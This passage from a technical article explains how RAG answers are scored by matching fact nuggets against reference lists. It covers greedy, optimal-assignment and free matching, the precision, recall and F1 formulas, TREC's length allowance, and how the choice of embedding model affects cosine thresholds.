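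The same argument applies to total similarity, because an accepted pair is always at least as similar as any pair it blocks. *ApproxJoin* (2025), a paper on finding similar sets in databases, describes this sort-and-accept procedure as a 1/2-approximate matching algorithm.

The greedy rule can miss a match only when some pair scores at or above θ and each of its two nuggets also scores at or above θ with another possible partner. In the leaf example, A2 could also be matched with R1, but R2 has no other possible partner, and no one-to-one rule can find a fourth match. Such pairs become rarer when duplicates are removed from both lists and more common when θ is lowered.

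### Optimal assignment

Optimal assignment uses the whole table to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example with x1 and x2, pairing x1 with y1 and x2 with y2 gives 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40. The other pairing gives 0.85 + 0.84 = 1.69, so optimal assignment selects it, and both of its pairs are above the threshold.

Trying every pairing soon becomes impractical, since two lists of ten nuggets can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. The usual method is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955 and named after the two Hungarian mathematicians whose work he built on. Common versions add one nugget at a time. If the best partner for a new nugget is already paired, the algorithm finds the chain of exchanges that loses the least similarity and re-pairs the nuggets along it. The greedy rule never revises earlier pairings in this way. Wullschleger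 and colleagues note that the running time grows with the cube of the longer list's length, but that this is rarely a problem because such lists are short.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function for this task. By default it minimizes the total of the values it is given, so an evaluator has to either set it to maximize or convert the similarities so that lower values mean closer matches. The function gives every nugget on the shorter list a partner, even R5 in the leaf example, a fact the answer never mentions. The evaluator therefore still needs the threshold to reject weak matches, and applying it before the assignment can give a different result from applying it after.

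Schmidt and colleagues apply it afterwards. They run the Hungarian algorithm on the similarities and then discard the weak pairs. *January Food Benchmark (JFB)* (2025) does the same to compare the ingredients that a model recognizes in a photo of a meal with a correct list. Applying the threshold last can lose a match, as these similarities show:

| | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| x2 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

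Pairing x1 with y1 and x2 with y2 gives a total of 0.99 + 0.45 = 1.44, and the other pairing gives 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. The algorithm chooses the first pairing because its total is higher. With θ at 0.7, the threshold then removes the pair x2 and y2, which leaves one match, although both pairs in the other pairing would have passed.

It can even leave no pairs. If the similarities, in the same order, are 0.80, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.20, the best total is 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30, and the threshold then removes both pairs. The greedy rule would have kept the pair at 0.80.

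The fix is to set every similarity below θ to zero before running the algorithm, and to ignore zero pairs in the result. With similarities of 0.99, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.45, the two possible pairings then total 0.99 and 1.42, so the algorithm chooses the second and finds two matches. With 0.80, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.20, it finds only the pair at 0.80.

Two matches aren't necessarily better than one, however. Two sentences with a similarity of 0.99 probably state the same fact, and splitting them up to make two pairs at 0.71 may replace one true match with two false ones. *Automated Cross-database Mapping of Atomic Energy-Level Data for Astrophysical Plasma Models* (2026) addresses this risk when matching atomic energy levels between two databases. Its algorithm maximizes the total amount by which the chosen pairs exceed the threshold, rather than their total similarity. In one of its examples, this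 keeps a single strong pair and gives up two pairs, at 0.72 and 0.78, that exceed the threshold only slightly. For nuggets with θ at 0.7, the same objective would keep the pair at 0.99, which exceeds the threshold by 0.29, over the two pairs at 0.71, which exceed it by 0.01 each. It would still find both matches in the table with 0.90, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.50, since 0.15 + 0.14 is more than 0.20.

### The largest possible number of matches

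An evaluator who only wants to know how many reference nuggets can be matched one-to-one can replace every similarity at or above θ with 1 and every other similarity with 0, then run the assignment algorithm. This treats all pairs at or above θ as equally good, so the highest total is the largest possible number of matches.

Optimal assignment with the threshold applied first usually finds the largest possible number of matches, but not always, because it maximizes total similarity. If it has to choose between three pairs at 0.99 and four pairs at 0.71, it takes the three, because their total is 2.97 and the total of the four is 2.84. This requires a chain of seven pairs in which each shares a nugget with the next, so it should be rare when θ is 0.7 and the lists are short.

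Treating all pairs alike also discards useful information. In the leaf example, the largest number of matches is three, but there are two ways to reach it because A2 can go with either R2 or R1. A developer who looks up which facts the answer covered would see a different list depending on which way was chosen. To choose by similarity, the evaluator can add the length of the shorter list to every similarity at or above θ and set all the others to zero. One extra match then always raises the total more than any gain in similarity could, and among sets of the same size, the evaluator picks the one with the highest total similarity.

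### Free matching

Free matching drops the one-to-one condition. A nugget counts as matched if any nugget on the other list is similar enough, even if that nugget already matches something else. The program only has to find the highest value in each row and column of the table and compare each one with θ, so it needs no assignment step.

*VSPO* (2025) uses this method to score a language model that writes questions an ontology (a formal description of the concepts in a field) should be able to answer. A generated question counts as valid if its cosine similarity to any expected question is above 0.7, and an expected question counts as matched if at least one generated question is similar enough to it. The two counts can differ, so precision and recall have separate numerators.

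In the leaf example, three answer nuggets (A2, A3 and A4) have a partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, but four reference nuggets (R1, R2, R3 and R4) do, because A2 matches both R1 and R2. A2 is false, yet under free matching it gets credit for covering two facts.

Free matching has an advantage when one list is split more finely than the other, since both halves of a divided A3 can match R3. But it also means an answer can raise its precision by repeating a nugget that matches. Repetition can't raise recall, since each reference nugget counts only once, but a vague answer nugget can if it is similar enough to several reference nuggets.

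Some measures go further and drop the threshold. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde et al., 2026) trains models to write reports on chest X-rays and rewards them for sentences that are close to those in a radiologist's report. One of its rewards uses the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each generated sentence to the nearest reference sentence, does the same from the reference side, and then averages the two results. Small improvements in wording can change this reward, which is useful in training, but it doesn't show which facts a report contains. The paper also tries the Hausdorff distance, which depends entirely on the one sentence, in either report, that is farthest from its nearest sentence in the other report.

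### How much the rule matters

The table shows how many matches each rule finds in the two main examples with x1 and x2 when θ is 0.7. The column headings give the similarities of x1 to y1, x1 to y2, x2 to y1 and x2 to y2.

| Rule | 0.90, 0.85, 0.84, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.71, 0.71, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal assignment, then threshold | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold, then optimal assignment | 2 | 2 |
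| Highest total excess over the threshold | 2 | 1 |
| Largest number of matches | 2 | 2 |
| Free matching | 2 on each list | 2 on each list |

For any table, the greedy count is never higher than the largest one-to-one count, which is never higher than the free count on either list. Greedy matching finds at least half as many matches as the largest one-to-one matching, but there is no fixed limit on how many times larger the free count can be. One answer nugget that resembles all 20 reference nuggets would cover all 20 under free matching, while a one-to-one rule would count it only once.

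These small tables were built to make the rules disagree. On real lists, greedy and optimal assignment seem to agree almost always. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, matches the events a model reports with the correct ones, usually ten or fewer per question. The greedy rule produced the same matching as the Hungarian algorithm on every row of its development sample. Wullschleger and colleagues briefly compared the two methods on sets of medical terms and noticed no difference. They kept the Hungarian algorithm because it guarantees the best total.

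Neither test used nuggets from long answers. Wullschleger and colleagues sampled sets of two to five medical terms, which leaves few chances for two terms to have the same best match, and their score adds up similarities instead of counting pairs above a threshold. In their toy example of a greedy mistake, the average similarity falls only from 0.84 to 0.80. When a threshold decides what counts, the same kind of mistake can lose a whole match. An evaluator with longer lists can check by running both rules on the same similarity tables, which takes almost no extra time once the embeddings exist. If the counts hardly differ, the greedy rule has the advantage of being easier to explain, and anyone can retrace its decisions from the sorted list.

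The choice between one-to-one and free matching affects which answers score well, so scores calculated under the two rules aren't comparable, even with the same nuggets, embedding model and threshold.

### Pairing by embeddings or by shared words

A matcher can also use similarity only to choose which items to compare, and use a separate method to judge whether they agree. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) does this for 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs by one artist that received a certain nomination. It pairs each item in a model's list with an item in the reference list by optimal assignment, and a language model then judges whether each pair agrees. For two lists of ten items, this takes ten calls to the judge instead of the 100 needed to judge every possible pair.

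Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair items using ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. To see whether embeddings would do better, they replaced it with cosine similarities from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model Bartles and colleagues also used, and rescored the answers of two language models. The score was the same for 91.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 94.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Average F1 fell from 0.346 to 0.3451 for Opus and from 0.253 to 0.2517 for Sonnet. People also checked 3,313 of the pairs made by word overlap and found 3,303 (99.7%) correct. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that embeddings add overhead without a measurable benefit for short items.

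Some of that stability comes from how hard the questions are. In the main results, 39.2% of Opus's answers scored zero, and if nothing in a list is right, the pairing hardly matters. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran observe that where the two methods disagreed, the item was usually wrong under either pairing. The judge is also slightly inconsistent. When they had it score the same Opus answers five times with the original pairing, only 86.3% got the same score every time. Some of the differences between embeddings and word overlap may therefore be due to the judge.

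The result may not hold for longer nuggets. The items in these lists are mostly names, titles, dates and numbers, which people seldom paraphrase, so an item and its correct match nearly always share words. Nuggets are sentences, and a nugget may share almost no words with its correct match, as with A1 and R1. Nuggets on one subject also share words, such as "chlorophyll" and "leaves" in the leaf example, with many wrong matches.

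*ListQA* also relied less on the similarities. They only had to rank the right partner above the others, and a judge could still reject the pair. In the method that Bartles and colleagues use, the similarity must also reach a threshold, and no judge checks the pair. A1 is closer to R1 than to any other reference nugget, so a judge would probably have seen that pair and accepted it, but with a threshold of 0.7 the method rejects it.

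## Computing precision, recall and F1

Once the software has chosen the matches, three counts are enough to score an answer. With one-to-one matching, these are the number of matches $k$, the number of reference nuggets $m$ and the number of answer nuggets $n$. Precision $P$, recall $R$ and F1 are

$$P=\frac{k}{n}\qquad R=\frac{k}{m}\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2k}{m+n}$$

The last step follows from substituting $k/n$ and $k/m$ into the formula and cancelling. F1 is therefore the share of all nuggets on the two lists that have a partner. It stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

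*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gives F1 in terms of errors, as TP/(TP + 0.5(FP + FN)), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For nuggets, these are $k$, $n-k$ and $m-k$, so the denominator is $(m+n)/2$ and the result is the same.

In the leaf example with θ = 0.7, the greedy rule finds three matches between six answer nuggets and five reference nuggets. Precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/5 = 0.6 and F1 is 6/11, or about 0.545. A reader who matches by meaning gets the same three scores, because the program makes one false match (A2 with R2) and misses one true match (A1 with R1), which leaves the number of matches unchanged. To find such errors, a developer has to compare the program's pairs with a person's.

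### Swapped formulas in print

Bartles and colleagues also write $m$ for the number of reference nuggets and $n$ for the number of nuggets the model produced. But their printed formulas swap precision and recall, dividing the matches by $m$ for precision and by $n$ for recall. For the leaf answer, these formulas would give a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. The error grows as the two lists differ more in length. With 10 matches, 12 reference nuggets and 36 answer nuggets, precision is 0.28 and recall is 0.83, and the printed formulas would swap these two values.

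F1 is the same either way, because swapping $m$ and $n$ doesn't change $2k/(m+n)$. The paper's main results are all F1 scores, so the swap doesn't affect them, but code that copies the formulas will report precision as recall and recall as precision. An easy test is to add an irrelevant nugget to an answer and score it again. Precision should fall and recall should stay the same.

### Scores under free matching

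When a nugget can match more than once, there is no single number of matches. Let $a$ be the number of answer nuggets that match at least one reference nugget, and $b$ the number of reference nuggets that match at least one answer nugget. Then

$$P=\frac{a}{n}\qquad R=\frac{b}{m}\qquad F_1=\frac{2ab}{am+bn}$$

*RAGChecker* (2024), a set of measures for diagnosing RAG systems, defines overall precision as the share of the claims in the response that the reference answer supports, and overall recall as the share of the claims in the reference answer that the response supports.

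| Matching in the leaf example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader, by meaning | 3/6 | 3/5 | 0.545 |
| Greedy one-to-one, θ = 0.7 | 3/6 | 3/5 | 0.545 |
| Free, θ = 0.7 | 3/6 | 4/5 | 0.615 |

Free matching raises recall because A2 now covers R1 as well as R2. The shortcut $2k/(m+n)$ no longer gives F1. Replacing $2k$ with $a+b$ gives 7/11, or 0.636, but F1 is the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.615.

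### True facts that the reference list leaves out

Five of the six nuggets in the leaf answer are true, so its factual precision is 5/6, but its nugget precision is only 3/6. For the reader who matches by meaning, the gap comes from A5 and A6, which are true but not on the list. The program does worse because it matches the false nugget and leaves three true ones (A1, A5 and A6) unmatched.

A low precision can therefore mean that the answer is wrong, that it is off topic, or that it includes correct facts missing from the reference list. Bartles and colleagues had models write nuggets from the question alone and, separately, from the question and the reference answer. Llama 3.3 reached an average F1 of 34% from the question alone, and 76% when it also had the reference answer and a worked example. Some of that gap is probably due to true facts that the reference answer omits, but F1 can't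 distinguish these from mistakes.

One of their reference answers, for example, recommends surgery without naming an operation. Contrary to their expectation, such omissions distort rankings when some systems give more of the missing detail than others. Suppose a list has ten reference nuggets. One system writes ten nuggets and matches seven, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.7. Another matches eight but also names several suitable operations, which brings its total to 16 nuggets. Its recall is 0.8, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. The second answer ranks lower on F1 even though it covers more of the list and may contain nothing false.

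Adding the same number of true but unlisted nuggets to two answers can reverse their F1 ranking. With five reference nuggets, an answer that matches three of its three nuggets has an F1 of 0.75, and one that matches four of its six has 0.73. If each answer gains four true nuggets that aren't on the list, the shorter answer's score drops more, to 0.50, and the longer answer's drops to 0.53. Rankings by recall don't change, because recall ignores unmatched answer nuggets.

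Whether to penalize extra facts depends on the use. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* gives the example of a question asking which country Albert Einstein was born in and an answer that also states Germany's population. The extra fact lowers F1 but not recall. The paper recommends recall when the user wants a particular piece of information and doesn't mind further details, and F1 when the answer should have the same structure as the reference.

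Precision can also be computed without the reference list. In the RAGTIME track, Lawrie and colleagues measure precision as the share of a report's sentences that are supported by their citations and recall as the share of nuggets the report covers, then combine the two into an F1 score. A sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it, and a nugget counts as covered only if the sentence that states it is supported.

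Under these rules, the sentences about the corky layer and the oak leaves would raise the leaf answer's score if they had suitable citations. The opening sentence would fail because it includes the false claim about longer days, so the answer would also lose credit for R1. Sentence support would be 3/4 and nugget coverage 2/5, for an F1 of 0.52. This method avoids penalizing true additions, but it requires citations and a person or program to check them.

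### The length allowance of TREC 2003

TREC's assessors could count the matched nuggets but not all the facts in a response, so they had no $n$ to divide by. Recall alone wouldn't do either. As Voorhees pointed out, a system could get a perfect score on every question by returning the entire document collection. TREC therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each matched nugget, vital or okay, earned the response an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. If $v$ is the number of vital nuggets matched, $o$ the number of okay nuggets matched, $V$ the number of vital nuggets on the list and $\ell$ the length of the response, then

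$$R=\frac{v}{V}\qquad \alpha=100\,(v+o)\qquad P=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell<\alpha\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\ell-\alpha}{\ell}=\dfrac{\alpha}{\ell} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The final score was a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)\,PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1. TREC set β to 5 in 2003. Voorhees called that value arbitrary, though it reflected the emphasis on content and the crudeness of the length measure. Lin and Demner-Fushman report that the organizers later decided it favoured recall too heavily and lowered β to 3 for 2004.

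The pilot's response about Christopher Reeve has a recall of 2/3. It matches two vital nuggets and one okay nugget, his activism, so its allowance is 300 characters. The response has about 170, so precision is 1 and the score with β = 5 is

$$F_5=\frac{26\times1\times\frac23}{25\times1+\frac23}\approx0.675$$

Now suppose that the system had padded the same response to 600 characters. Precision would fall to 300/600 = 0.5. How much that costs depends on β:

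| β | 170 characters | 600 characters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.658 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.645 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.229 |

With β at 5, halving precision barely lowers a system's F score. The choice of β also affected the pilot's rankings. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system that averaged about 165 characters per response rose from fourth place to first, and one that averaged about 1,240 fell from sixth to last.

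The allowance is large for an answer written in short, plain sentences. The leaf answer has about 230 characters without spaces, and its three matches give it an allowance of 300. Its precision under TREC's rule would be 1, so A5 and A6 would not lower it, but neither would the false A2.

### Why lists of different lengths cap F1

A one-to-one rule can't make more matches than there are nuggets on the shorter list, so $k\le\min(m,n)$ and

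$$F_1=\frac{2k}{m+n}\le\frac{2\min(m,n)}{m+n}$$

With 12 reference nuggets and 36 answer nuggets, the highest possible F1 is 24/48 = 0.5. An answer would score that even if it covered every fact on the list and the matcher made no mistakes. The cap depends only on the ratio of the two lengths:

| Length of the longer list ÷ length of the shorter | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 |
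| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 |

With the average list lengths that Wanner and colleagues report, one-to-one matching would limit F1 to about 0.71 for questions with a single answer (12 reference nuggets and 22 facts) and to about 0.91 for open-ended questions (24 and 29). An average F1 of 0.65 would therefore be close to the limit for single-answer questions but well below it for open-ended ones.

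Correcting each F1 score by dividing it by its cap gives $k/\min(m,n)$, which is recall when the answer list is longer and precision when it is shorter. This discards the information that F1 was meant to add. It is more useful to publish the average $m$ and the average $n$ with the scores, so that readers can work out the cap. If the answer lists are longer because the splitter cut the same facts more finely, splitting both lists again under one guideline removes the cause.

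Free matching has no such cap, since all 36 answer nuggets could match something on a list of 12.

### Weighting nuggets by importance

The formulas so far treat all nuggets as equally important. To change that, an evaluator can give each reference nugget a weight $w$ and divide the total weight of the matched nuggets by the total weight of the list:

$$R_w=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{matched}}w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i}$$

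Lin and Demner-Fushman use this formula with their assessors' votes as the weights. They scale the weights so that the highest weight for each question is 1, which doesn't change recall for a single question because the scaling factor cancels. Counting only vital nuggets is the same as giving vital nuggets a weight of 1 and okay nuggets a weight of 0.

With weights, the two errors in the leaf example no longer cancel. Suppose ten assessors vote, and R1 gets 10 votes, R2 gets 4, R3 and R4 get 8 each, and R5 gets 2, for a total of 32. A reader finds R1, R3 and R4, so recall is 26/32, or 0.81. The program finds R2, R3 and R4, so its recall is 20/32, or 0.63. If only R1, R3 and R4 are vital, vital recall is 3/3 for the reader and 2/3 for the program. Comparing the program's weighted scores with a person's can therefore reveal matching errors that don't show up in the plain counts.

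Restricting recall to a few vital nuggets makes each matching decision affect the score more. Three of the 50 questions in TREC 2003 had only one vital nugget, so recall on them was either 0 or 1. Weighting nuggets by several people's votes makes recall change in smaller steps. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that adding a second assessor's votes significantly improved the rankings' agreement with each assessor's own rankings, and that adding further assessors made no significant difference.

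Wanner and colleagues also propose a yes-or-no warning that flags any answer missing even one vital nugget. It flags a long answer about the number of planets that omits "eight", an omission that barely lowers ordinary recall. When the matching relies on embeddings, a single missed match can trigger the warning. In the leaf example, R1 would trigger it even though the answer states that fact.

Weighting precision takes more work because each answer produces new nuggets that need labels. Wanner and colleagues have a language model label them, then calculate the share of vital claims that a trusted source supports. Their precision therefore measures truth independently of the reference list.

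### Averaging over questions

A test usually has many questions, and there are several ways to turn their results into one score. Averaging per question, or macro-averaging, computes F1 for each question and takes the mean. Pooling all the nuggets, or micro-averaging, adds up the counts first. For $Q$ questions these are

$$F_{\text{macro}}=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{2k_q}{m_q+n_q}\qquad F_{\text{micro}}=\frac{2\sum_q k_q}{\sum_q (m_q+n_q)}$$

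Suppose the test consists of the leaf question and a second question with 20 nuggets on each list and 18 matches. Their F1 scores are 0.545 and 0.9. The macro-average is 0.72, while the micro-average is 42/51, or 0.82, because the second question supplies most of the nuggets. Micro-averaging weights each question by $m_q+n_q$. Since $n_q$ depends on the answer, a system that writes longer answers to the questions it answers best gives those questions more weight in its own score.

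TREC averaged scores per question. Lin and Demner-Fushman tried both this and pooling the nuggets across questions with Pourpre, their word-counting scorer. With β at 3 throughout, pooling lowered the correlation with TREC's official rankings from 0.89 to 0.85 for 2003, from 0.83 to 0.79 for 2004 and from 0.71 to 0.60 for 2005. Some drop is unsurprising, since averaging per question matches TREC's own method, but the 2005 drop is large for a choice that papers often mention only in passing.

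The term "macro F1" is also ambiguous. Some researchers average the F1 scores, while others average precision and recall separately and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compares these formulas for classifiers, where the averages run over classes instead of questions. It proves that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average F1, that the gap can approach 0.5, and that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

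The same arithmetic applies to nuggets. Suppose that a system gives two nuggets for a question with 20 reference nuggets, and both match. For another question, with two reference nuggets, it gives 20 nuggets, and two of them match the two references. Precision and recall are 1 and 0.1 on the first question and 0.1 and 1 on the second, so F1 is 0.18 on each and the average F1 is also 0.18. But average precision and average recall are both 0.55, so the F1 computed from those averages is 0.55, a respectable score for a system that gave an unbalanced answer to each question.

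Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least say which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the F1 of averages can't be broken down by class and is harder to interpret. With nuggets, a developer couldn't trace a change in the overall score to particular questions.

### Empty lists

If a system returns nothing, or the splitter finds no facts in its answer, precision is 0/0. Opitz and Burst set precision, recall and F1 to zero whenever the denominator is zero, which is sensible here if the question has reference nuggets. The F1 formula $2k/(m+n)$ then gives zero without a special rule.

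Leaving empty answers out of the average can make a system look better than it is. If a system answers 50 of 100 questions, each with a precision of 0.8, its average precision is 0.8 over the questions it answered and 0.4 over all 100 if empty answers count as zero.

If the reference list is empty, no answer can score above zero. Voorhees records that TREC dropped a list question in 2004 after the assessor decided it had no correct answers. The same problem arises when an evaluator counts only vital nuggets and a question has none. If the test includes questions that a system should decline to answer, empty reference and answer lists mean that the system correctly declined, and the evaluator can set the score to 1 or report these questions separately.

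TREC's formula also needs a rule for responses that match nothing. Such a response has an allowance of zero, so precision and recall are both zero and $F_\beta$ is 0/0. Software has to return zero instead of stopping with an error.

### How long answers raise recall

Under matching rules that find the largest number of matches, adding a fact to an answer can raise its recall but never lower it. Longer answers also tended to cover more nuggets in TREC's 2026 RAG track, where a language model decided which nuggets each answer covered. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), one team's report, compares answers to the same question and finds an average Spearman correlation between length and coverage of 0.42 in one batch of results and 0.72 in another, where the nuggets were also produced automatically. The report cautions that length goes together with other differences between systems, so the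 correlations don't prove that writing more raises coverage, though they suggest that fully automatic scoring may favour long answers.

A length limit restrains this. The limit was 400 words in the 2024 track, for which Pradeep and colleagues measured only recall. According to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), the limit for 2026 was 1,024 words, and the track also compared answers in pairs and checked their citations. RAGTIME cuts reports off at its length limit before scoring them, and most 2025 runs exceeded that limit.

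F1 discourages padding less than one might expect. Suppose that an answer has $k$ matches and its author considers adding one more nugget, which has a probability $p$ of producing a new match. The expected F1 goes from $2k/(m+n)$ to $2(k+p)/(m+n+1)$, which is an increase whenever

$$p>\frac{k}{m+n}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

The leaf answer has an F1 of 0.545, so any nugget with more than a 27% chance of a new match is worth adding. This threshold is lower for answers with a lower F1, so they benefit more from guessing.

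*Insider Knowledge* (2026), a study of how much RAG systems can gain from knowing how they will be graded, reports recall and nugget density, which is the number of covered nuggets divided by the number of sentences. A reader finds three covered nuggets in the leaf answer's four sentences, a density of 0.75. Without the sentences on the corky layer and the oak leaves, its density would be 1.5 and its recall would still be 0.6. But a writer can also raise density just by joining short sentences into long ones.

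## Choosing the embedding model

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which pairs reach the threshold, and the embedding model determines how similar each pair is. If an evaluator changes the model and leaves θ at 0.7, the leaf answer can go from three matches to five, because models are trained to give some pairs higher similarity scores than others, but not to make those scores a particular size.

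### How an encoder learns what is similar

Sentence encoders, the models that compute sentence embeddings, learn from pairs of texts that belong together. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small model that Bartles and colleagues used, there were 1.17 billion such pairs, according to Superlinked, a company that makes software for running embedding models. The program that trained it is available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 / train_script.py* repeats four steps:

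1. Take a batch of 1,024 pairs and compute an embedding for every text.
2. Compute the cosine of the first text in each pair with the second text in every pair.
3. Compute a loss, which is low when each text is much closer to its own partner than to the other 1,023 candidates.
4. Adjust the model slightly to lower the loss.

This pulls partners together and pushes all other texts in the batch apart. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of the first text in pair $i$ with the second text in pair $j$, the loss for pair $i$ is

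$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much a small difference in cosine counts. The program multiplies cosines by 20. The SBERT documentation defines this multiplier as $1/T$, so $T$ is 0.05.

Adding the same amount $c$ to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{c/T}$, which cancels, so the loss depends only on the differences between cosines. A true partner at 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.7 give the same loss as a true partner at 0.5 and a wrong one at 0.3. The loss therefore doesn't require unrelated sentences to have cosines near zero.

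A lower temperature lets the model succeed with smaller differences between cosines. With $T$ at 0.05, a gap of 0.2 makes the true partner's term $e^4$, or about 55, times as large as the wrong one's. With $T$ at 0.01, a gap of 0.04 does the same. In a discussion on Hugging Face's *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* page, a developer of the E5 family of encoders says that the models' temperature of 0.01 pushes the cosines into a narrow range but improved ranking in preliminary experiments. Temperature can't fully explain the narrow range, though, because *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) found that lower temperatures spread embeddings more evenly, which should keep unrelated texts further apart.

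The training pairs also determine what the model treats as similar, and in many pairs the two texts don't state the same fact. SBERT's *Natural Language Inference* page gives the example of "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a sport". The first sentence implies the second but says more. The MiniLM program can also load Reddit comments paired with the text they respond to, and the two may share little more than a subject. A high cosine is therefore stronger evidence that two nuggets share a subject than that they state the same fact.

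### Why 0.7 means different things in different models

Hugging Face's *E5-large* page puts the model's cosine similarities at around 0.7 to 1.0 and recommends relying on their order rather than their absolute values. Hugging Face's *bge base en* page gives a range of about 0.6 to 1 for the first BGE models, another widely used family. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 model can produce much lower cosines. In the Sentence Transformers example with two lists of three sentences, its cosines for unrelated pairs ranged from slightly below zero to 0.28.

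One user on Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences* page reported that an E5 model gave a similarity of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.82 for "here" and the meaningless string "ajkshdk". If every pair in the leaf example reached 0.7, the greedy rule would match all five reference nuggets, and F1 would be 10/11, or 0.91. Any other answer with six nuggets would get the same score, even if it were about an unrelated topic.

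*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares six encoders on the same 1,379 sentence pairs. People had rated the pairs for similarity, and Tacheny converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the Spearman correlation between cosines and ratings, the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8, and the share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8. The last column gives this second share after calibration.

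| Encoder | Correlation with ratings | Pairs at or above 0.8 | Of these, rated similar | Rated similar after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
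| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

The encoders have similar correlations, but a threshold of 0.8 affects them differently. People rated 24.5% of all the pairs at least 0.8, so the 29% for gte-base is hardly better than accepting every pair. Yet gte-base orders the pairs slightly better than all-MiniLM-L6-v2 does. An evaluator who judges encoders at someone else's threshold could reject a good one.

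Tacheny calibrated each encoder by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts its cosines to the scale of the human ratings. At a calibrated threshold of 0.8, people had rated 80% to 85% of the pairs accepted by each encoder as similar, so most of the difference between encoders was in scale. The rest came from how the encoders ordered the pairs, which no choice of thresholds can change. Two encoders disagreed about which of two pairs had the higher cosine in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the encoders compared.

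The scale can also change between versions of one model. According to Hugging Face's *bge base en v1.5* page, the BGE developers released version 1.5 in September 2023 partly to reduce high scores for unrelated texts. Scales also differ between models. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a cosine of 0.71 indicates a strong match with BGE-small, while E5-small needs about 0.92 for equivalent quality. These figures are for detecting reused code, so they show how far apart two thresholds can be but aren't suitable settings for nuggets.

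### Rescaling the cosines or replacing them

To spread out E5's similarities for the word "cat", a user in the model's Hugging Face discussion rescaled them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This gave 1 for "cat" itself, 0.20 for "mouse", 0.09 for "house" and 0 for "clock". In nugget matching, rescaling each answer's table separately can produce false matches, because the best pair in every table gets a 1 even if the answer covers nothing. Rescaling all tables with the same two fixed values avoids this, but it has exactly the same effect as choosing a different θ.

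Another option is to replace cosine similarity with a different formula. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 formulas on 19 encoders and seven datasets. On the ten encoders whose embeddings vary fairly evenly across dimensions, the best alternative improved the Spearman correlation with the datasets' labels by an average of only 0.001. On the other nine, where one dimension accounts for an unusually large share of the variation, the gain was 0.055.

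Nearly all the encoders trained on pairs were in the first group, including E5-large, despite its high cosines. A component shared by all embeddings raises every cosine but adds no variation. E5-large therefore needs a higher threshold, and a new formula would help very little.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that cosine similarities can be arbitrary or not even unique in some simple linear models. The proof doesn't apply to sentence encoders, which are not linear and are trained using cosines directly, but it is a good reason to check their similarities on real pairs.

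### Prefixes, shortened vectors, length and language

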